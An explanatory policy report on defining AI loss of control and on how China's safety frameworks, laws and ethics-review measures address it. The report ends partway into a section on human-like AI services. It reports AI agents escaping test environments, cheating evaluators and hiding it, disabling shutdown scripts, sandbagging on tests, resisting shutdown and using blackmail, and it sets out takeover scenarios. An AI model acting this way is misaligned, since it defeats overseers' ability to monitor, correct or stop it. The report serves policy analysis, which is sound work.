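# How governments have turned concern about losing control of AI into binding rules

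## What loss of control means, and how to tell whether a policy is binding

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the possibility long before any machine came close to it. Governments took it up much later. In 2023, the countries that met at Bletchley Park in England listed problems of control among the risks of the most capable AI. Several governments have since written of a threat to human survival, and China's national AI Safety Governance Framework refers to "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

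Official texts about losing control of AI may require an AI company to do a great deal or nothing at all. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the danger is and what makes a text binding.

### Definitions and degrees

The most widely used definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition's definition ended with "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether scenarios with an extremely costly recovery counted. The 2026 definition explicitly includes them.

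Other bodies set the bar lower. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can get that ability back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, has a similar test: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. (The panel consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed.)

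*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of definition matters. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The event arguably fits the European definition, because the users had failed to direct the system reliably, but it does not fit the International Report's, because they could easily regain control. A law with the wide definition will cover many small failures, while a law with the narrow one may apply only when nobody is in a position to enforce it.

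Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose degrees in place of a single line. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario on two axes: severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three degrees came out of this:

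- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national-level emergencies.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

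Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, a large war and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The scale provides useful vocabulary but is a rough measure. The team used a single estimate of economic cost for both axes, so the graph has only one real dimension. The cheapest scenario comes to $30 billion, so none of the 12 is an example of Deviation. Extinction is also easier to price than a partial disaster, as the team concedes, and may take up more of the sample for that reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has its own scale. Level 5 on that scale is a fundamental failure of control mechanisms with few options left for containment, which is a national emergency but falls short of extinction.

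Besides severity, loss of control can be divided into active and passive kinds. In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they have come to rely on AI for their decisions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also distinguish cases by speed, since some researchers fear a quick and open takeover and others an accumulation of small dependencies over years. Passive loss of control is hard to legislate against. A law requiring tests before release may help catch a system that resists shutdown, but it does little to stop government officials from signing AI recommendations they no longer read.

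### From lost control to human extinction

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control can occur only if an AI system has the capability to undermine human control, has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

The propensity is the hardest of these to picture because it can arise without anyone programming it. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and what the model learns may differ from what they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any better. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals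 conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Concealment and resistance to shutdown help a misaligned system that can plan achieve almost any goal, because it cannot achieve the goal once people have switched it off.

Barrett and colleagues describe two ways such a system could gain control of critical infrastructure. People might install a highly capable model in nuclear command, a power grid or the financial system and then lose control of it. Or the model might spread through such systems by itself, because access to them would serve whatever goal it has. It could then divert essential resources or damage the natural systems that keep people alive. Extinction would be a side effect and would not require the model to be hostile. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a similar account in a November 2026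 lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He said many people might die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep the environment habitable. Nobody has observed this whole sequence, and the examples of the coin and the flattered evaluators are evidence only for its first step.

Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. When someone uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, the model follows instructions and the harm comes from the person's aim. Bengio and colleagues therefore class loss of control as a malfunction and treat malicious use separately. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, but they need different remedies. Screening customers and blocking dangerous requests will hinder a terrorist but will not stop a model that evades its developer's monitoring, so even a strict law on AI-assisted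 weapons can fail to address loss of control.

### The dispute over how likely it is

Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, still failed at long tasks, and researchers had mostly seen rudimentary evasion of oversight in laboratories.

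Both reasons weakened within months. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that in July the UN panel expected agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and found no scientific guarantee that they would not violate instructions. The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International Report, said that the three conditions had come together in a real system. But the panel as a whole gives no probability or date for a severe loss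 of control, and it does not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

In the lecture, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and he put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current path there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Unlike the 10% figure, this is an estimate of what AI will be capable of, not of whether it will take over. Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board, so his warning is harder to dismiss as an outsider's alarm, but the numbers are one expert's judgement and nobody can check them against past takeovers. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that people do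 not know how to keep superintelligence under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Doubters in 2026 seldom deny that AI agents have escaped their test environments. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major incidents, but objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures the other issues. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) criticizes disaster scenarios that spread fear and point to no realistic policy. Heiterates a term from an earlier essay for them, the "Skynet fallacy", named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, still finds it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of a container, and expects failed alignment to cause a catastrophe sooner than malignant machines would.

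A deeper disagreement is about how quickly AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. Two of them argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, against treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, but in the trio's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. If they are right, governments have longer to prepare and should spend more of that time making society resilient. However, the events at OpenAI count somewhat against relying on slow adoption, because the agents involved obtained access that nobody had granted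 them.

Legislatures cannot wait for this argument to be settled, but writing a rule before then is difficult. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Early action may lock in measures that do not work, while delay may leave people exposed. They add that researchers still struggle to say when a model is likely enough to undermine control that precautions should be mandatory.

### Levels of legal force

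A binding rule is one whose breach has a legal consequence that a court or authority can impose. Lawyers use the term soft law for official guidance, principles and declarations that carry no penalty of their own. In descending order of force, the main kinds of document are these:

| Document | Who makes it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The penalties in the statute |
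| Regulation | A ministry or agency, under a power that a statute grants | Penalties, within the limits of that power |
| Code that gives a presumption of compliance | Experts, industry or officials, under a statute | No penalty for leaving the code, but the company must show by other means that it obeys the statute |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
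| Guideline | A ministry, agency or official committee | No direct penalty |
| Declaration | One or more governments | Nothing; the text expresses the governments' own intentions |

The labels can be misleading. The EU's AI Act is called a "regulation", the EU's name for a law that applies directly in every member state, but it belongs in the top row because the EU's legislature passed it. A standard can move up the table if a statute requires it, because a company that ignores the standard then breaks the statute. Under the AI Act, following certain European standards creates a formal presumption of compliance. Guidelines can also influence companies. A court may consult them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and companies that depend on official goodwill may follow them without any threat of a fine.

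The table includes a bill only if the legislature has passed it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025, describes loss of control in seven clauses, but introducing it imposed no duties on anyone.

Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. On its own, a framework is a promise the company can rewrite. A statute can change that by requiring the developer to publish a plan and penalising departures from it, although the company may still choose much of the content.

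### Five questions to put to a policy

A document's rank does not settle the matter, since statutes often open with aims that no court would enforce against a company. Five questions get at the content:

1. Does the text name loss of control?
2. Does it impose a duty about it?
3. On whom?
4. Does anyone outside the company check?
5. What follows a breach?

A text can count as naming loss of control without using that exact phrase if it describes the problem, such as a model that evades monitoring or cannot be shut down. General references to "safe" or "trustworthy" AI are too vague to count. A binding duty is usually worded with "must" or "shall" rather than "should" or "is encouraged to". What the duty requires also matters, because publishing its view of a risk is much easier for a company than reducing the risk.

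The third question usually leads to a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Courts cannot easily measure capability, so laws tend to identify these models by the computation that went into training them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and laws count the total used in training. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

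training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts to find out whether a rule applies. The drawback is that the figure measures computation rather than capability, and Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

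A text is binding only if it imposes a duty on someone and sets a consequence for breaching it. A rule can bind without outside checking, but breaches then come to light mainly through accidents, leaks and whistleblowers. A text that never names loss of control may still impose very strict duties on some other subject.

An invented example shows how a policy can name the concern without binding anyone: "Developers of advanced AI should ensure that their systems always remain under human control." The word "should" creates no duty, and "advanced" is so vague that any company can claim the sentence doesn't apply to it. The sentence also provides for no checks and no consequences if a developer breaches it. It is a principle, and would remain one even if a parliament copied it word for word into a statute.

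A redraft as a rule might run:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or using it internally, a developer must test whether the model can evade monitoring or prevent its own shutdown. The developer must give the results to the Safety Authority 30 days in advance, and the Authority may repeat the tests. If any test shows that the model can do either, the developer must not release or use it. The Authority may fine a developer in breach up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover and may order it to shut the model down.

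Every question now has an answer. The text describes loss of control as two abilities that a laboratory can test for, and it places the duty on an identifiable group of companies. An authority can check compliance itself, and a breach carries a financial penalty. This assumes that the text is in a statute, or in a regulation made under one, because the same "must" in a guideline would have no legal effect.

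Even so, the rule has gaps. Models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release. The rule also applies only when a model is released or used internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in training and evaluation, so a developer could have complied fully with the rule during the break-in.

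## Stating the concern: China's three safety frameworks

China has described the danger of losing control of AI in three versions of one official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. None of them is binding, but Chinese regulators often turn such texts into technical standards and sometimes into rules. The wording on loss of control has changed each time. In 2024 it described something that future AI might do, and by 2026 it included things that models had already done.

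### Who writes the frameworks, and why they bind nobody

The publisher is a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). It sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and has more power over AI than any other Chinese regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the CAC guided the work on version 2.0 and that TC260 released it together with the national computer emergency response centre. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list the technical organisations closest to the government, along with research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

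TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance on Version 3.0, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre inside the CAC.

The regulator's involvement gives the framework influence but no legal force. TC260 can recommend practices, but it cannot fine companies for rejecting them. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the risk management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary for American companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains that version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but is a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. On the five questions set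 out earlier, the framework names loss of control and assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, but it sets no consequence for neglecting them.

The CAC may prefer a non-binding framework for now. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that the yearly framework maintains its influence in the meantime. Standards can follow a framework quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

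### How the wording changed

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's diplomatic programme on AI, and it dealt mainly with flaws in AI systems and dangers in how people use them. But one passage, recounted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain external resources by itself, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, creating a risk that it would compete with humans for control.

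Most of this sequence follows the usual reasoning about misaligned systems, because extra computing power and copies on several machines make a system harder to shut down. Self-awareness is the exception, since a system can evade shutdown without it. Still, the passage was new for an official Chinese text of this kind. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the document China's first AI safety governance framework and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks.

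Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that its preface attributed the revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models. The loss of control scenario now began with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which the system would gather resources, copy itself and seek power. That addition matters to regulators because tests on each new model should give some warning if capabilities grow steadily, but a sudden leap could make the last round of tests useless.

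The drafters also added a governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Loss of control had previously been one entry in a list of risks, and it now became a reason for governing AI. The phrase about human survival entered the discussion with this principle, which a commentary on the CAC's website said was meant to guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development.

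TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, keeps the principle's title and much of its purpose, but the text under it now focuses on agents. It identifies agents getting out of control as a prominent risk. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Human survival appears in a different principle, the first of the five, which promises timely measures against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. An introductory paragraph also calls for research into shared international guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

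Version 3.0 still includes the long-term scenario. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The framework also still lists escape from human control among the risks that AI may bring to society as a whole.

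The larger change is that loss of control now appears among the ordinary technical defects of models as well. Under "behaviour that deviates from expectations", the drafters write that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box gives three examples from industry reports:

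- Some models continued a task after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real external systems.

The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, although the drafters name no company. They conclude that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust.

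Agents come up repeatedly in the rest of the document, which sorts their specific risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Most of these are security problems, as when an attacker hijacks an agent's goal by feeding it false data. But under cybersecurity, the document also describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. It says this could, in a severe case, cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

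Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing of *shikong* (失控), the Chinese term for loss of control, as applied to AI. In general use, the term can mean that a machine no longer works as its rules or users require, or that people can no longer manage it. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf is "out of control" in the first sense. Readers therefore need the surrounding text to tell whether an official who uses the word has human extinction in mind.

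### The countermeasures

The main safeguard in version 2.0 is that people keep the final decision. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first and calls for a human control system at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, version 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. One-click control lets a human operator intervene with a single command.

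A command to stop works only if the model cannot interfere with it, and version 3.0 itself reports models that disabled their shutdown scripts. A reliable switch would have to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as in the hardware or in a separate account that controls its computing power. Leaving the final decision to a human offers little protection against passive loss of control, because an official who approves everything unread still formally makes the decision.

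Risk grading is meant to determine how much protection a system needs. Version 2.0 introduced three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Version 3.0 keeps all three and calls for safeguards that match the grade. A translation tool in one office would presumably rank low on every factor, and an autonomous agent that manages a province's electricity would rank high. TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme to their field. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

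The grading system also suits products better than research. A model still in training has no customers and no particular use, so two of the three factors would tend to lower its grade, however capable it is.

For version 3.0, officials have put most of their emphasis on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system in which companies evaluate themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Developers would repeat tests throughout a system's life and change them as the technology changes. Li also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out new technology under supervision and correct mistakes. Both proposals appear in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same article, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre concedes that regular professional testing still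 has gaps, including in tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

### Official commentaries and Chinese leaders' statements

Chinese authorities often publish expert explanations alongside a policy document. Sheehan and Singer treat these as a useful but imperfect guide to how officials will apply the document. The explanations for version 2.0 gave loss of control a prominent place. The commentary on the CAC's website mentioned "AI breaking loose" as a possible scenario. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates. In Hong's view, this discussion brought existential risks into policy considerations, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

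A year later, the emphasis had changed, and state media coverage made version 3.0 look like a document about product safety. The experts quoted by CNR, the state radio broadcaster, discussed testing, data protection and the division of responsibilities, and none of them mentioned a model escaping human control. Wen Yuheng spoke of agents whose actions in virtual space now have effects in the real world, but did not mention human survival. The text of version 3.0 contains more on models that resist control than this coverage suggests.

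Chinese leaders have moved from general remarks about safety to explicit ones about control. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven most senior leaders, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he also said a driver cannot accelerate on a highway without working brakes. On 28 February 2025, Xi Jinping led a study session of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, that treated AI safety as part of national security. Concordia AI notes that the session put AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety. This gave the subject official standing, but grouped it with hazards that the state already manages.

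The Politburo has also heard from at least one scientist who worries about loss of control. Zheng Nanning briefed its members on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, Zheng warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The content of the Politburo briefing is not public, so the later warning shows only that its members chose an adviser with this concern.

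In July 2026, on a first visit to the same conference, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Xi also called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on AI and compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate.) Xi repeated the phrase about human control at the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while President Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

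Xi's speeches affect what officials write, though they impose no duties on companies. In July, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent abuse of AI. Two months later, version 3.0 listed the same four items in the same order in its principle on preventing loss of control. Either the drafters copied the speech, or they and the speechwriters worked from shared material. In both cases, the principle now carries the authority of China's leader, and a ministry that wants to write a rule on loss of control can cite it.

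### How seriously Beijing takes the risk

Observers disagree about whether the framework is more than diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer argue that it is. The CAC released version 2.0 in 2025 during China's own Cybersecurity Week, and a week later took a separate, vaguer initiative to the United Nations. One would expect a launch at an international event if Beijing had written the framework mainly to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer see stronger evidence in the record of turning the framework into domestic standards. They also point out that the party has its own reason to worry, because an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too. They conclude that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic.

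They qualify this heavily. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and the aim of controlling politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They expect that to continue and judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in both words and actions.

Concordia AI's reporting suggests that concern has grown among experts and, more slowly, among politicians. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, published a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. They called for international agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", and for emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments and stop the deployment of models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* said the report could influence the CAC, but noted that the official summaries of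 the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Xi's speech the following July suggests that the subject has since reached China's top leadership.

The best evidence that officials see loss of control as a remote concern comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In a 58-page report of November 2025, CAICT ranked AI risks by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated loss of control and self-awareness in a future human-level AI a "medium-low priority", judging the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low. Data leaks from customer service chatbots ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are likely, though less damaging. CAICT still recommended long-term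 monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

This ranking method favours harms that are already happening. This is sensible when deciding what inspectors should do next month, but it can leave a rare and irreversible disaster near the bottom of the list until it is close to happening. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from the CAC, so its ranking is weak evidence of what the framework's drafters believe.

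Some of TC260's own work, however, pays less attention to loss of control. China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A 90-page TC260 study of agents concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* saw some concern about human control in the study, because it included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) also questions Beijing's motives abroad, arguing that China used earlier AI safety talks with the United States mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

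CAICT's position has shifted since the ranking. In January, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) still observed that global attention was moving from large-scale risks to those that hold back industry. But it also described experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when facing shutdown. In February, CAICT added loss of control, deception and self-awareness to the benchmark it uses to test models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The low ranking depended on loss of control being unlikely in the near term, which was easier to defend in November 2025 than after agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026.

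On the whole, the evidence favours Sheehan and Singer's reading, with their qualifications. A government that saw loss of control only as a talking point would have little reason to describe disabled shutdown scripts in a manual for its own regulators. But China's taking the danger seriously does not mean it will accept slower progress to avoid it. Version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

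## Giving the concern legal force: Chinese laws, agent rules and standards

China has no dedicated AI law. Its binding rules on AI are spread across general statutes and ministry rules for particular kinds of service, and most concern content, personal data or vulnerable users. Some of the official concern about loss of control appears in these rules, usually as a demand that people keep the final say over a system. The rule closest to an enforceable duty on developers requires an ethics review, which the developer's own committee normally carries out.

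### Which documents can carry a penalty

A Chinese document's title is a weak guide to its force, because ministries use words such as "measures" for texts of different rank. From the top, the ranks that matter here are:

- **Laws**, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes.
- **Administrative regulations**, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues.
- **Departmental rules**, which ministries and agencies such as the CAC publish by formal order.
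- **Normative documents**, a broad class of notices, opinions and guidelines that steer officials and companies.
- **Standards**, of which only the mandatory national ones bind companies directly.

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, texts in the top three ranks (laws, regulations and departmental rules) can create penalties, but normative documents, the fourth rank, cannot. A departmental rule can set fines only up to a ceiling, generally 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A normative document can only refer to penalties that a higher-ranking text already provides.

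### The Cybersecurity Law and the filing of AI services

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of the texts considered here. The Standing Committee revised it in October 2025, for the first time since it took effect in 2017, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, providing data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) points out that the article creates no new obligations for developers and is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which lists general tasks for the state.

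A company therefore cannot breach Article 20, and it carries no penalty. The revision also raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan, but that fine is for neglecting ordinary network security duties. Article 20 is useful in practice because regulators can cite it as a basis for more specific rules.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven agencies issued as a departmental rule in 2023, bind companies. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Regulators punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

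This system has a named duty, an outside check and a consequence, but it is not mainly about human control of the model. TC260's 2024 requirements for the assessments list 31 risks, most of them about prohibited political content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of people's rights. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, similarly finds in *China's new AI rules* that the Interim Measures focused on content, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

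The Interim Measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use does not have to file anything. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, defended this approach in *Science* in 2025, arguing that exempting research and open-source models helps innovation. They suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, mainly because people might misuse open ones. For loss of control, however, the research exemption is the larger gap. A rule like China's would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

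### Ethics review, which reaches research

The *AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures (Trial)* (2026) partly fill that gap. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued them on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect. They apply to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. The draft had required one only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this qualification, according to Concordia AI.

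Suppose a company wants to develop an agent that runs a chemical plant. Before starting, the project leader applies to the company's committee, or to an outside review centre if that committee cannot review the project competently. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to review it, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

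Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" in Article 15, the committee should consider whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control, direct and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. After approval, the committee checks the project again at least once a year in most cases. If the risks have changed, it can suspend or end the work.

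The chemical plant agent would probably need a second review. According to 中国电子报 (China Electronics News), the list for expert review has three categories, one of which is highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. The responsible ministry or province assembles a panel of experts, who have 30 days to check the committee's opinion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. But Article 26 lets a project skip the expert review if it already goes through filing or approval as a generative AI service and that process covers ethics. Some of the most capable general-purpose models may therefore never go through this outside review.

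Despite their title, the measures probably rank as a normative document rather than as departmental rules, which rank higher. Ministries publish departmental rules by order, but the measures carry the serial number of a joint ministerial document. Article 32 is consistent with the lower rank, because it sets no fine of its own and refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The last, which is the most relevant, allows authorities to stop research that violates scientific ethics, recover public money, confiscate illegal gains and, in serious cases, bar offenders from state-funded projects for a period. Some of these sanctions matter less to a private company that funds its own research than to a university.

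The design also relies heavily on developers policing themselves. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this approach to China's 2023 rules on science ethics, which gave institutions the primary responsibility for reviewing themselves. A committee whose members work for the developer may hesitate to stop an expensive training run. The article on control gives the committee questions to consider but doesn't directly order the developer to build a working override. So although a developer must hold the review, it may not be breaking the rules if its committee approves a weak override.

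Officials are still working out how to apply the measures. In May, MIIT began a pilot programme in provinces that have national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the ethical risks that prompted the programme, which suggests that reviewers will look for other risks before loss of control.

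### Human-like AI and a softened takeover duty

In the measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, regulators wrote a demand for human intervention into a binding rule. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text in April. It covers services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors.

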